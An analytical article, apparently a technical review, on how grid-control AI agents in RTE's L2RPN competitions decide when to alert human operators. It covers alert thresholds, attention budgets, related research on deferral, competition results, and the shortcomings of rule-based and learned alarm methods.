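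None of these measures is reliable with few failures. If an agent warns of half its failures, the standard error of that share is about 18 percentage points in a test with eight failures and about 6 points in a test with 80. The 2023 environment provides 832 weekly scenarios, according to Artelys, so an evaluator could set aside 240 of them and expect about 80 failures from an agent that fails one week in three. Better agents fail less often, so testing them requires more weeks.

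Even with enough failures, the measures partly reflect how well the agent runs the grid, since a stronger agent's remaining failures may be harder to foresee. To compare only the alert rules, an evaluator can attach each rule to the same grid-control agent and fix the random seeds for both the agent and the environment, as RTE recommends for reproducibility. Alerts do not change the simulated grid, so if the agent's control actions do not depend on its alerts, it will face the same attacks on the same lines and fail at the same moments under every rule. Any difference in the measures then comes from the alerts.

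## When an alert is worth its cost

Scoring rules apply after a scenario has played out, but an agent has to decide whether to alert its operator before then, with only an estimate of how likely the agent is to fail. How high that estimate should be before the agent interrupts the operator depends on how much a warning would help and how much harm a needless alert would do. Under an attention budget, it also depends on whether the agent might need the operator more later.

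### The threshold without a budget

Suppose an agent can send as many alerts as it likes. Let p be the probability that it fails, B the benefit of having warned the operator if it does, and C the cost of a needless alert if it does not. The alert is worth sending when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

- p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

Under the default rewards for line alerts, B is 12, because a failure scores +2 with an alert and −10 without one. C is 2, because when no failure occurs, the agent scores −1 if it alerted and +1 if it didn't. The threshold is therefore 2/14, or 1/7, so an agent trained on these rewards should alert when its chance of failure is above about 14%. The official 2023 score from RTE may imply a different threshold.

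Here p is the probability that the grid fails within an hour, given that the opponent attacks the line. RTE's code scores an alert only after an attack, so the chance of an attack multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Even if the opponent rarely attacks a line, an agent that would fail one time in five after losing it should keep an alert on it.

A larger penalty for unwarned failures lowers the threshold. If the reward for an unwarned failure is −s and the other rewards stay the same, B is 2 + s and the threshold is 2/(4 + s).

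| Reward for an unwarned failure | Benefit of a warning (B) | Alert when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| −4 | 6 | 1/4 |
| −10 (default) | 12 | 1/7 |
| −20 | 22 | 1/12 |
| −36 | 38 | 1/20 |

Low thresholds are harder to apply well. At a threshold of 1/20, the agent has to distinguish a 3% chance of failure from an 8% chance, which takes far more data than distinguishing 30% from 80%.

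In a control room, an operator who prepares for the loss of a line does the same work whether or not the line trips, so the chance of losing the line would not cancel out. If the preparation costs c and the line has a chance a of tripping, the alert is worth sending when a × p × B > c. The same alert is worth more in a thunderstorm than on a calm day, although the default rewards treat the two alike.

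B would change too, because the default rewards are given for the warning itself, while a real warning is useful mainly if the operator can act on it. B is then roughly the cost of the blackout multiplied by how much the warning raises the chance of preventing it. If an agent is certain to fail in two minutes, p is 1, but alerting gains little because the operator has so little time to act.

### The price of attention

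Each alert uses up part of the attention budget, which the agent might need later. In the 2021 competition this was the only drawback of a needless alarm, so without the budget an agent should have sent an alarm at every step.

Dynamic programming can put a price on the attention. The method works backwards from the end of the scenario and finds, for each step, the best score the agent can expect from then on. Call this score Vₜ(s, α), where α is the current budget and s is everything else that matters, including the state of the grid, the forecasts and any recent alarms. With the alarm cost κ, recovery rate μ and cap A of the 2021 budget, Vₜ(s, α) is the larger of these two values:

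- R_alert(s) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′, α − κ)], if the agent alerts
- R_silent(s) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′, min(α + μ, A))], if it stays silent

R is the expected score from the present danger, E is an average over the possible next states s′, and V is zero once the scenario has ended. Rearranging gives the rule for when an agent with enough budget should alert:

- R_alert(s) − R_silent(s) > E[Vₜ₊₁(s′, min(α + μ, A))] − E[Vₜ₊₁(s′, α − κ)]

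The left side is the immediate gain from the alert. The right side is the difference in future value between keeping the budget and spending it. Alerts do not change the simulated grid, so this difference comes entirely from the budget.

The agent gives up the least by sending an alert when its budget is full. The budget can't grow past its cap, so staying silent adds nothing, and sending an alert still leaves enough for two more. The spent unit would block an alert in the next 16 hours only if at least three more dangers worth an alert arrived in that time. If such dangers arrive at random about once a day, the chance of this is about 3%. After the agent spends its last unit, even one such danger in that time would go without an alert, and the chance of at least one is nearly 50%.

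Engineers have studied nearly the same problem for sensors whose small batteries recharge from sunlight or vibration. *Finite-Horizon Optimal Transmission Policies for Energy Harvesting Sensors* (Vaze and Jagannathan, 2014) proves that a sensor with m units of energy should transmit when the immediate reward plus the future value of m − 1 units exceeds the future value of m units. The sensor can compute these values in advance if it knows how rewards and energy arrivals vary.

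*Achieving the Age-Energy Tradeoff with a Finite-Battery Energy Harvesting Source* (2018) covers sensors that send updates to keep a receiver's information fresh. It proves that the best age threshold for sending an update never rises as the battery fills. *Age-Minimal Transmission for Energy Harvesting Sensors with Finite Batteries* (2018) calculates these thresholds for a four-unit battery. With one unit left, the sensor should wait until the receiver's information is 1.636 time units old. The threshold falls to 1.243 with two units, 1.005 with three and 0.602 with a full battery, so a nearly empty sensor waits about 2.7 times as long as a full one.

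The comparison with grids is imperfect because the age of information grows predictably, while dangers on a grid cluster during storms and winter peaks. An agent that expects a storm should raise its threshold for alerting the operator before the storm arrives, even if its attention budget is still full.

A queue of work similarly raises the threshold for involving a human. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which a language model either answers questions itself or passes them to human experts, whose queue has limited length. The best policy passes on a question when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for the review plus the penalty for the extra delay it will cause later. As the queue fills, the language model should therefore answer some questions that it would have passed on when the queue was shorter. With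 the penalties used in the experiments, the best policy never passes on a question if the language model's answer is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the experts are idle.

A queue of unfinished work may describe a control room better than an attention budget that recovers at a fixed rate, because a difficult alert would delay the next one for longer. Modeling the queue would require a record of how long operators spend on each alert.

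In *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024) consider a fixed total budget for human decisions that is never replenished. They point out that the machine should defer only when a human would do enough better to justify using the budget. Their ideal policy would adjust to the remaining budget, but it is too hard to compute when decisions use different amounts, so they compare their algorithm with a policy that ignores how much is left.

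The 2021 budget is simpler in this respect because every alarm uses the same amount of it. A budget that starts at a whole number can take only 577 values between 0 and 3. But the grid has far too many possible states to list in a table, so an agent would have to approximate V, perhaps from its current chance of failure, the time of day and the steps left in the scenario.

### A worked example with one alert left

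This example uses invented numbers to show how a limited budget makes an alert worth saving. An agent has one alert left and will not get another. It faces a series of dangers. At each one, it learns the exact chance of failure, p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A failure ends the run, and the agent earns 1 point if it warned of that failure and 0 otherwise.

At the last danger, the agent should always alert, since a leftover alert is worth nothing. This earns half a point on average.

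With one more danger to come, alerting now is worth p on average. A saved alert is worth nothing if the agent fails now and 1/2 if it survives, which has probability 1 − p. The agent should therefore alert when p > (1 − p) × 1/2, or when p is above 1/3.

If two more dangers are still to come, the agent needs to know what one alert would be worth if saved for them. At the first of the two, the agent will get the larger of p and (1 − p)/2, which averages 7/12 over all values of p. It should therefore alert now when p > (1 − p) × 7/12, which means p above 7/19, or about 0.37.

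The factor 1 − p appears because a failure ends the run. If the agent saves its alert and then fails, it loses both the point for warning and any chance to use the alert later. Greater danger now gives the agent more reason to alert and also lowers the value of saving the alert, because the agent is less likely to reach the next danger.

When failure ends the run, the threshold never exceeds 0.38, however many dangers remain. If the run continued after a failure, the saved alert would keep its full value and the thresholds would be 1/2 and 5/8. With many dangers remaining, the threshold would approach 1, because the agent could wait for a near-certain failure.

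This matters for agents that learn in a simulator. After a real blackout, operators need the agent's alerts again once power returns, so an agent trained on scenarios that end at the first failure may use its last alert too readily. In the example, the average danger has a 50% chance of ending the run. The effect would be weaker if most dangers had a chance of only a few percent, because the scenario would usually continue whether or not the agent sent an alert.

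The same calculation gives the thresholds for an agent with more alerts.

| Alerts left | One more danger to come | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

A threshold of 0 means the agent has enough alerts for every danger and should always send one. With three more dangers to come, the threshold for an agent with three alerts is less than a fifth of the threshold for an agent with one. A single fixed threshold would make the agent too cautious with a full budget or too quick to use its last alert.

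In this example, a needless alert uses up budget but carries no other penalty. To account for both a penalty and a budget, let D be the value of a saved alert if the scenario continues. The agent should then alert when p > (C + D) / (B + C + D). The default rewards for line alerts assume no budget, so D is 0 and the threshold is 1/7. If a budget made each saved alert worth 2 points, the threshold would rise to 1/4, and at 10 points it would be 1/2.

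### Alerting now or waiting

An agent that expects trouble this evening can alert the operator now or look again in ten minutes. Waiting usually improves the forecast of demand and wind, and the agent may find a remedy in the meantime, but it leaves the operator less time to study the problem. The agent can't make this choice using only a threshold on the probability of failure, because a 30% chance of failure in 50 minutes calls for a different response from a 30% chance in 15 minutes.

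Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent estimates a 30% chance of failure in 40 minutes. An operator warned now would prevent 80% of such failures. Waiting 20 minutes to warn the operator would reduce that to 50%, but by then the agent can determine for certain whether it can cope. A blackout counts as 100 units of harm and a needless alert as 10.

- Alerting now is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 17.
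- Waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, with no needless alerts.

Alerting now is slightly better than waiting. But if the budget were low and the penalty for a needless alert were 20, alerting now would be worth only 10, and the agent should wait. A low budget can therefore delay an alert as well as prevent it. With a full budget, the agent could alert now and send an update later.

The decision equation already allows for waiting, because an agent that stays silent can still alert at the next step. To use it, the agent needs to estimate the probability of failure, when the failure would come, and how much its forecast is likely to improve.

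The choice between alerting now and waiting arises mainly with problems that build up slowly, such as an evening peak. Waiting does not help an agent predict a sudden line loss, and once a line is overloaded there is little time to wait. Under the 2021 score, an alarm sent an hour before a failure earns nothing, even if the failure is certain, so the agent has to wait in some cases where a real operator might prefer to know sooner.

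In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) analysed a similar choice for software agents that lack a piece of information. Each agent can search for the answer, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or do other work. They found that an agent with other work may be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer in the meantime. In one example, the person is available half the time and the answer has a 50% chance of being in the records. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, while an agent with one more task should ask at once. Asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is still the better policy overall.

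A grid-control agent can always keep testing remedies while the operator studies the problem. That favours early alerts, provided the agent can cancel one when it finds a remedy. Wang and colleagues found that the option to withdraw a question can itself make it better to ask sooner. An agent can drop a line alert at any step, but a regional alarm uses up budget permanently. A partial refund for alarms cancelled within a few minutes would encourage earlier warnings, although the operator would already have lost some time.

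Delay can do more harm on a grid than in their model, where each period of waiting for an answer adds a fixed penalty. A late response to a grid overload can lead to cascading failures.

### Methods that learn when to ask for help

A hard cap on requests avoids the need to calculate a value for the operator's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested caps of one to three questions on eight language models that handled customer-service tasks with simulated users. Without a cap, the models asked 2.84 questions per session. The caps cut a measure of the user's effort by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of their task score.

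An agent with a cap still has to choose which questions to ask. Zhang and colleagues added a step that checked each question against the user's earlier answers, which cut the effort by a further 13% with little loss in score. A grid agent could likewise check whether the operator already knows about an overload before sending another alarm. The study also gives some reason to think that some alerts should use more of the budget than others. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which was more demanding matched the effort measure 75% of the time.

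Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, came closer to solving the decision equation. In their experiments, a small language model carried out household tasks in a text simulation and could ask a stronger model for help. They ran the tasks with help given at random moments and used the results to estimate the chance of success in each situation, with and without help. They then set a penalty for each request and used dynamic programming to find where the extra success justified the extra requests. If the resulting plan included too many requests, they raised the penalty and recomputed the plan without running the tasks again. Finally, they trained a model to imitate the plan.

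On the harder of two kinds of task, the small model succeeded 30% of the time without help and 67.5% of the time with help at every step, which took an average of 7.8 requests per task. The planned policy succeeded 62.5% of the time with an average of one request. Requesting help at random about as often gave 47.5%. The planned policy's advantage over random requests amounts to only six of the 40 test tasks and could be partly chance.

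Asking for help whenever the chance of success fell below a threshold did no better than asking at random, at 42.5%. Help would raise the chance just above the threshold, the small model would take over and get stuck, and the cycle would repeat. A grid-control agent could waste its budget in a similar way if it sent an alarm each time the risk crossed a fixed threshold.

Planning from recorded runs should suit simulated grids, because a developer could record thousands of scenarios once and test any number of alert policies on the same recordings. In the household tasks, help changed what happened next, so separate data was needed with and without help. Recordings of a real control room would have the same problem.

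The limit on requests is a weaker match, because Min and colleagues controlled the average number of requests per task, while the attention budget is a strict limit at every moment. Their trained model also made more requests than planned. At the lowest penalty per request, it made 2.2 requests per task instead of the planned 1.1. A grid agent that used twice its planned attention would be blocked.

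A simpler trigger is lack of progress. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025), a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube. During training, it could ask for help from a program that stood in for a human expert. It asked only when its performance got worse or stopped improving, with a fixed budget of questions and a minimum gap between them. After 50,000 training steps, it succeeded every time and had used 13.2% of the budget. An arm that always asked did too but used 26.6%, and one that never asked succeeded 61% of the time.

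But an arm that asked at random did just as well with 12.6% of the budget. The experiment therefore shows that the arm needed fewer questions, but it doesn't show that stalled progress is a good sign of when to ask them. Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest that the task was too easy for the timing to matter.

The arm asked for help while learning, whereas an operator needs alerts from an agent already at work. The method also has less progress to measure on a grid, because the agent's job is to prevent problems, not to move towards a target like the arm's cube. The agent could watch whether an overload is shrinking, but if it waited three steps to be sure, the line would be about to trip. Slower signs, such as a steady loss of spare capacity over an hour, might give enough notice.

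Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, also considered whether help would be useful. Their robot explored unfamiliar ground, and when it got stuck, a human supervisor could give it a new point to head for. They trained an alert policy on 134 simulated episodes to predict how much ground the robot would cover alone and after help. The policy tended to alert the supervisor when the robot was unlikely to progress alone and help was likely to work.

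In 40 situations replayed with and without help, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. In 100 further simulated runs, the robot also explored more under the learned policy than under a rule that sent an alert whenever the robot stopped moving or found nothing new for about ten seconds.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking images of objects the robot had detected. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 100.

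| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | no alerts | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Time to recover after an alert (seconds) | no alerts | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences in alerts, useful help, area and workload were statistically significant, but those in recovery time and trust were not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fewer and better alerts did not increase trust because the simple rule was easier to understand, as it responded to things people could see, such as the robot stopping. Workload was highest with no alerts, since people had to keep checking on the robot themselves. An attention budget does not count this checking. But the participants were mostly novices, and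 the study covered only one kind of task.

For grids, the most useful idea is to predict the benefit of help as well as the chance of failure. An operator gains little from an alert about a problem that the agent will solve alone or that nobody can solve. The replay test would also work on grids, with an operator taking over in one copy of the simulation and the agent carrying on in the other.

The robot's policy would not transfer to grid control, because a stuck robot can usually wait safely for help, whereas delay is unsafe when a line is overloaded. The policy also had no alert budget. It sent 10.7 alerts in ten minutes, about as many as a grid-control agent would send in a week at the 2021 recovery rate. A year at that rate would give only about 550 examples of operator responses, so most of the training examples would have to come from operators working through simulated scenarios.

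## How the competition agents raised alerts, and how well they did

The best agents of 2021 used fairly simple rules to decide when to send a regional alarm. The published descriptions mention minimum gaps between alarms, but no calculation of what a saved alarm might be worth later. Most of the public information comes from Marot and colleagues, who organised the competition. Van der Sar and colleagues knew of no paper by any winning team, although RTE's *External Contributions* links to code for the first four agents.

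### What triggered an alarm in 2021

The winning agent, Xd_silly, sent an alarm only when it could not find a remedy for an overload. It worked in five steps:

1. A neural network quickly estimated how candidate actions would change the spare capacity on the lines.
2. The agent used these estimates to search for good sequences of up to four actions.
3. It checked the most promising sequences in the simulator.
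4. If one of them relieved the overload, the agent followed it and sent no alarm.
5. If none did, the agent sent an alarm, unless it had sent one less than three steps earlier.

Searching several moves ahead prevents some needless alarms. If an overload can be fixed well in three moves but not in one, an agent that looked only one move ahead would alert the operator unnecessarily. However, the search did not account for uncertainty. If demand rose faster than expected halfway through a sequence, the agent could face a serious problem before it had sent any alarm.

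According to van der Sar and colleagues, the winning agent also had emergency measures. It changed generator output when switching could not solve a problem, and it tested line disconnections in simulation if failure looked likely at the next step.

The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, had a simpler controller. When the grid was in danger, it simulated 208 actions taken from a 2020 entry and chose the one that left the lowest maximum line loading. Its alarms came from either a rule or a learned model. The rule was triggered by an overload while a line was out of service, with at least five steps between alarms. The model estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, as a percentage, and the agent could send one if the estimate was above 70%. On validation scenarios, adding the model to the rule raised the alarm score by a few points.

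The rule did not account for whether the agent was about to clear the overload itself, so the runner-up tended to react to any overload that appeared. The learned model may have helped with this, but its 70% threshold did not change with the remaining budget.

The third-placed agent, maze-rl, used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible actions and their simulated consequences. Because these simulations can reveal a critical situation early, the team used the tree to decide on alarms as well as actions. The agent's alarm score was slightly below the runner-up's, so this more elegant approach had no clear advantage over rules.

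Most agents in the series leave the grid alone until the highest line loading passes an activation threshold, which makes early alarms difficult. An agent that starts looking for a remedy only when a line is almost full can't discover any earlier that there is no remedy. However, waiting improved control when Van der Sar and colleagues tested several thresholds on a small grid without attacks. Agents that trained and ran with a threshold of 0.99 completed 92.6% of the test scenarios, compared with 13.0% for a threshold of 0.8.

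### The 2021 leaderboard

The competition attracted 100 participants. Marot and colleagues give these final scores for the top five:

| Rank | Agent | Total | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| 2 | SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| 3 | maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| 4 | IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| 5 | lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

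The winner finished 9.8 points ahead of the runner-up. Alarms have a weight of only 0.3, yet they account for 6.2 of those points.

The top two agents each survived 16 of the 24 test weeks. An agent with that record and no relevant alarms would have an alarm score of 0, because eight penalties of 200 points cancel out sixteen scores of 100. The top two's positive alarm scores therefore came from relevant alarms. Without those alarms, the winner would have scored about 42 in total and finished third. This supports Marot and colleagues' conclusion that the competition gave entrants enough reason to work on alarms as well as control.

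The two agents used the operator's attention quite differently:

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a relevant alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget (maximum 3) | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |
| Control actions per week | 23.5 | 26.5 |
| Most control actions in a week | 38 | 64 |

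Across all the test weeks, the winner was unable to send an alarm for a total of about 48 hours, and the runner-up for about 326 hours. The difference in relevant alarms is much less impressive because it comes from a single failure.

### Ten minutes' notice, usually for the wrong area

Marot and colleagues list the best alarm before each failure. The notice in this table is the time from that alarm to the failure.

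| Week | Winner's notice | Winner's score | Runner-up's notice | Runner-up's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December (a) | 10 minutes | −200 | 10 minutes | −200 |
| December (b) | 45 minutes | 56 | 40 minutes | 64 |
| February | 10 minutes | −200 | 15 minutes | 24 |
| January (a) | 20 minutes | 42.7 | 75 minutes | −200 |
| January (b) | 35 minutes | 66.7 | 45 minutes | 56 |
| June | 35 minutes | 100 | survived | 100 |
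| March | survived | 100 | 10 minutes | −200 |
| November (a) | 40 minutes | 64 | 10 minutes | −200 |
| November (b) | 10 minutes | −200 | 20 minutes | 42.7 |

With 100 points for each of the other weeks, these scores average 55.4 for the winner and 41.1 for the runner-up. Both averages are higher than the leaderboard's alarm scores, but the order is the same.

Together, the agents missed seven failures. In six of them, the agent sent an alarm only 10 minutes before the failure, just too late to count. Marot and colleagues observed that this often happened right after an attack on one of the high-voltage lines. The timing also fits the protection rules, under which a line trips about 10 minutes after an overload first appears.

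With one more step of notice, each of these six alarms would have scored at least 24 points instead of losing 200. Each agent had three of them, so its alarm score would have been at least 28 points higher.

The agents did worse on location than on timing. Of the nine relevant alarms, only the winner's alarm in June got full marks for its area. The other eight each scored two thirds of what their timing alone would have earned. Some of those eight may have named several areas, including the right one, which RTE's code scores the same as a wrong area.

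An agent that guessed one of the three areas at random would average three correct out of nine, and would get one or none right about one time in seven. The result therefore doesn't prove that the agents did worse than guessing, but it gives no sign that they did better. One likely reason for the low score is that an alarm based on an overload names the area where the overload is now, while the agent's own actions move power around over the next half hour, so the final cascade can start somewhere else.

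Entrants had little incentive to fix this. If all nine alarms had named the right area, the winner's alarm score would have risen by about 5 points and the runner-up's by about 4, far less than the 28 points gained by giving one more step of notice.

In five of the weeks in the table, the two agents' grids failed within 75 minutes of each other, probably because both faced the same difficult conditions. Each agent gave a relevant alarm in three of those five weeks. The winner's extra success came from warning of failures that the agents did not share.

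Some alarms were also well timed by chance rather than through good forecasting. In December (b) and January (b), the grid failed late in an attack, and both agents gave between 35 and 45 minutes' notice. Marot and colleagues at first took this as a sign of planning skill, but both agents had run out of attention budget and would probably have sent another alarm later if they could. The alarm that counted was the last one their budget allowed, and it happened to fall in the right window. A further alarm would not have lowered the score, but the operator would have received a series of alarms with no indication of which to act on.

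### One evening in January

In the week labelled January (a), the runner-up both wasted alarms and controlled the grid poorly. Near the start of the week, it sent two alarms where the winner sent one. In the early evening of the third day, it sent another alarm and ran out of budget. It then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout. Marot and colleagues thought the agent had no plan and was choosing whatever looked best at each step. The grid failed 75 minutes after the alarm, so the alarm was too early to count.

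A real operator might have found that alarm useful, since 75 minutes is more than enough time for a careful study. But the operator could not have learned from the alarm that the agent's next dozen moves would make things worse, and by then the agent had no budget left for an update.

The winner got through the same evening with four actions. It kept the grid running until 95 minutes before the end of the week and still had enough budget to warn the operator 20 minutes before the failure.

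Marot and colleagues concluded that both agents were reliable, but neither selective enough about when and where a failure would occur nor careful enough with the operator's attention. They did not yet consider the agents trustworthy.

### How many alarms came before a failure

The published results give alarms per day but not totals, which can be estimated from how long each agent ran the grid. The winner completed 16 weeks of 2,016 steps each and ran for another 5,871 steps in the weeks it failed, or about 132 days in all. At 0.63 alarms a day, it sent about 83 alarms. The runner-up ran for about 136 days and sent about 106.

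Five of the winner's 83 alarms (about one in 17) were the best relevant alarm before a failure, compared with four of the runner-up's 106 (about one in 26).

These figures depend on two assumptions: that the daily averages cover only the time each agent ran the grid, and that each warned failure had only one relevant alarm. If the averages cover all 168 days of the test, the totals rise to about 106 and 131. The published table lists only the best alarm for each failure, but the minimum gaps between alarms would allow the winner up to three in the scoring window and the runner-up two. At those limits, relevant alarms would make up 18% of the winner's total and 8% of the runner-up's. Under any of these assumptions, the grid survived after the great majority of alarms.

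The alarms were still far better than random ones. Alarms sent at random moments, at the same daily rates, would have given relevant warning of about 2% of failures, compared with 63% and 50% for the agents' alarms. The agents clearly recognised dangerous periods but could not tell which of those periods they would survive.

An alarm can be justified even if the grid then recovers. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of failure perfectly and sends an alarm whenever that chance is one in seven. The grid will survive after six of every seven alarms, though all seven were justified. The 2021 score also encouraged agents to send alarms when failure was unlikely, because it did not penalise needless ones.

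The simulation had no operator, so every recovery came from the agent's own actions or from luck, such as a fall in demand. An evaluator could separate justified alarms from poor ones by copying the simulation at each alarm and running it forward a hundred times with different demand and attacks. If the grid failed in 20 of those runs, the alarm was reasonable even if the grid survived the original run, but if it failed in none, the agent had probably misjudged its own abilities.

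### Why better rules helped the weaker agent more

The organisers tested a simple overload rule with an idle agent and with an expert agent, which simulated many remedies before acting. They then tried to improve the rule.

The original rule had missed failures mainly because the agent had too little budget left or because the collapse came too soon after an attack.

Their second rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack (an N-1 simulation), so that an alarm could come before the attack. If the highest predicted loading exceeded a threshold and there had been no recent alarm, the rule sent one for the area where the overload would occur.

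| Successful alarms | Idle agent | Expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overload rule | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| With N-1 simulation added | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The simulation recovered seven of the idle agent's ten missed failures, but only three of the expert agent's fourteen. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 21 against 13 about one time in 40.

The most important reason for the gap is that the N-1 simulation left out the agent's response. The idle agent did not respond, so the simulation accurately showed what would happen next, but the expert agent's response could determine whether the grid survived.

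Simulating the agent's response as well would take much more computing. Suppose an agent tests 208 actions at each decision. Checking how it would handle the loss of each of ten lines over the next hour would take 120 simulated decisions, or about 25,000 simulations, in every five-minute step.

The expert agent also relied on simulation to choose its actions. If the simulator showed a danger with a known remedy, the agent applied it and prevented the failure. Its remaining failures therefore included many that the simulator had not predicted in time, and an alarm rule based on the same simulator would tend to miss them too. A source less dependent on the simulator, such as a model trained on the agent's past failures, might catch some of them.

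The expert agent also used some of its budget on overloads that it then cleared, whereas an idle agent tends to fail at its first serious overload, often with most of its budget left.

The expert agent raised successful alarms for 13 of its 24 failures (54%), close to the 56% that the two best competition agents achieved together. The organisers' rule may still have been worse than the competitors' methods, because the expert agent was a weaker controller and its failures may have been easier to foresee. The experiment also counted only successful alarms, not the needless ones each rule sent. Marot and colleagues concluded that rules alone were not enough and that a learned alarm model deserved further work.

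### The example agent for line alerts

The example agent for line alerts from RTE (2023) is a starting point for developers, and its default controller does little more than reconnect lines. At each step, the agent chooses a control action. Then, for each line that can have an alert, it simulates taking that action and losing the line, one step ahead.

The agent ranks the lines by the number of overloads their loss would cause and uses the highest loading to break ties. Lines whose loss would immediately end the scenario rank first. The agent then raises alerts for the worst 30% of the lines, but only where the highest predicted loading is at least 0.99, so it may raise none when loading is low.

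The ranking can put dangers in the wrong order. A line whose loss would leave two others at 1.01 times their limits ranks above a line whose loss would leave only one other at 1.8 times its limit. The two slight overloads may be easy to clear, while the severe one could be much harder.

The 30% limit also fits poorly with the default alert reward. Suppose that losing any one of five lines, out of ten, would be fatal. An agent maximising the reward should raise alerts for all five, because the reward penalises a missing alert far more than a needless one, but the limit allows only three. The limit makes more sense as a way to protect the operator's attention.

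The example agent has the same basic weakness as the organisers' second rule from 2021. It checks for overloads one step after the loss, not for failure within the hour. With a weak controller, the two will often occur together. A strong controller would clear many of those overloads, and most of the alerts would be false. A developer adapting the example for a better agent would also need to simulate that agent's response.

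### The 2023 results

RTE ran the 2023 competition with the Île-de-France region, with a grand prize of up to €500,000, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023). Artelys, the company that reports winning it, published these scores for the top three:

| | Total | Operating score | Renewables score | Alert score |
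|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second contender | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third contender | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys finished 0.85 points ahead of the second contender because of its alert score. It led by 12 points on alerts, which had a weight of 0.25, so they added 3.0 points to its lead in the total. Renewables reduced that lead by 2.0 points and operation by 0.2.

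Artelys takes its alert score as evidence that its agent was better at foreseeing its own failures. This is plausible because the top two agents had nearly equal operating scores, which suggests that they survived about equally often. But the operating score combines the cost of running the grid with the cost of blackouts, so agents with the same score may have failed a different number of times. The company's white paper doesn't report the number of alerts, failures or false alarms, so we can't tell how much of the agent's lead came from better warnings.

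It is also unclear how the agent produced its alerts. The white paper describes separate modules that decide when to act, change the topology, adjust generation and return the grid to its normal layout, but no alert module. The Artelys team presented the agent in *Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation* (Lair, Bossavy and colleagues, 2024), and the company showed it again in the slides *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (Renault, 2026), but neither explains the alert rule. The agent already simulates its actions before taking them, so it could have simulated each line loss and raised an alert when it found no remedy. That would be a natural design, but no public source confirms that Artelys used it.

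Accounts of who won in 2023 also conflict. In their survey, Van der Sar and colleagues name a different agent, LJN-2024, as the winner and put Artelys second. They describe the event as a repeat of the 2022 competition, which had no alerts. A programme from TU Delft lists three other teams as the winners of its own 2023 edition, so Van der Sar and colleagues may have combined two separate events. Artelys' ranking fits its published scores, but those scores come from the company itself.

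Another track of the 2023 competition tested whether agents could cope with a more realistic simulator. Artelys' score fell from 66.24 to 61.74 when the simulator changed, then rose to 63.29 after retraining. The agent's control skills transferred fairly well, but the scores exclude alerts, so they don't show whether its warnings did too. This matters because an alert rule that relies on simulation could become less accurate when the real grid behaves differently from the model.

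Van der Sar and colleagues' April 2025 survey lists no later competition with alerts, but developers have continued to use the 2023 data. In the blog post *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, danglive used 208 weekly scenarios to compare three ways for an agent to coordinate its actions across the grid's three zones.

| | Weeks survived | Operating score | Alert score |
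|---|---|---|---|
| Zones act independently | 135 of 208 | 58.93 | 35.07 |
| One agent for the whole grid | 149 of 208 | 61.29 | 42.94 |
| Zones act in order of priority | 150 of 208 | 61.50 | 44.61 |

The versions that survived more often also had higher alert scores. The post describes no alert rule, so the higher scores may have come entirely from better control, because an agent that survives more attacks has fewer failures to warn about.

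Control skill does not seem to fully explain the alert scores. The best version had almost the same operating score as Artelys' agent, 61.50 against 61.52, but its alert score was 16.5 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two agents may have faced different test weeks, but a gap that large suggests that the choice of alert rule matters a good deal.

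## Models that predict the agent's own failure

N-1 simulation shows what a line loss would do to the grid but not how the agent would respond. A model trained on the agent's past runs can learn both. It uses the current state of the grid to estimate the chance that this agent will fail within a set time, such as 25 minutes or an hour. The estimate must come early enough for a person to act, when the grid may still look normal. The 2021 runner-up's learned alarm model was an early step in this direction, though it improved on a simple rule by only a few points.

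### Forty thousand failures

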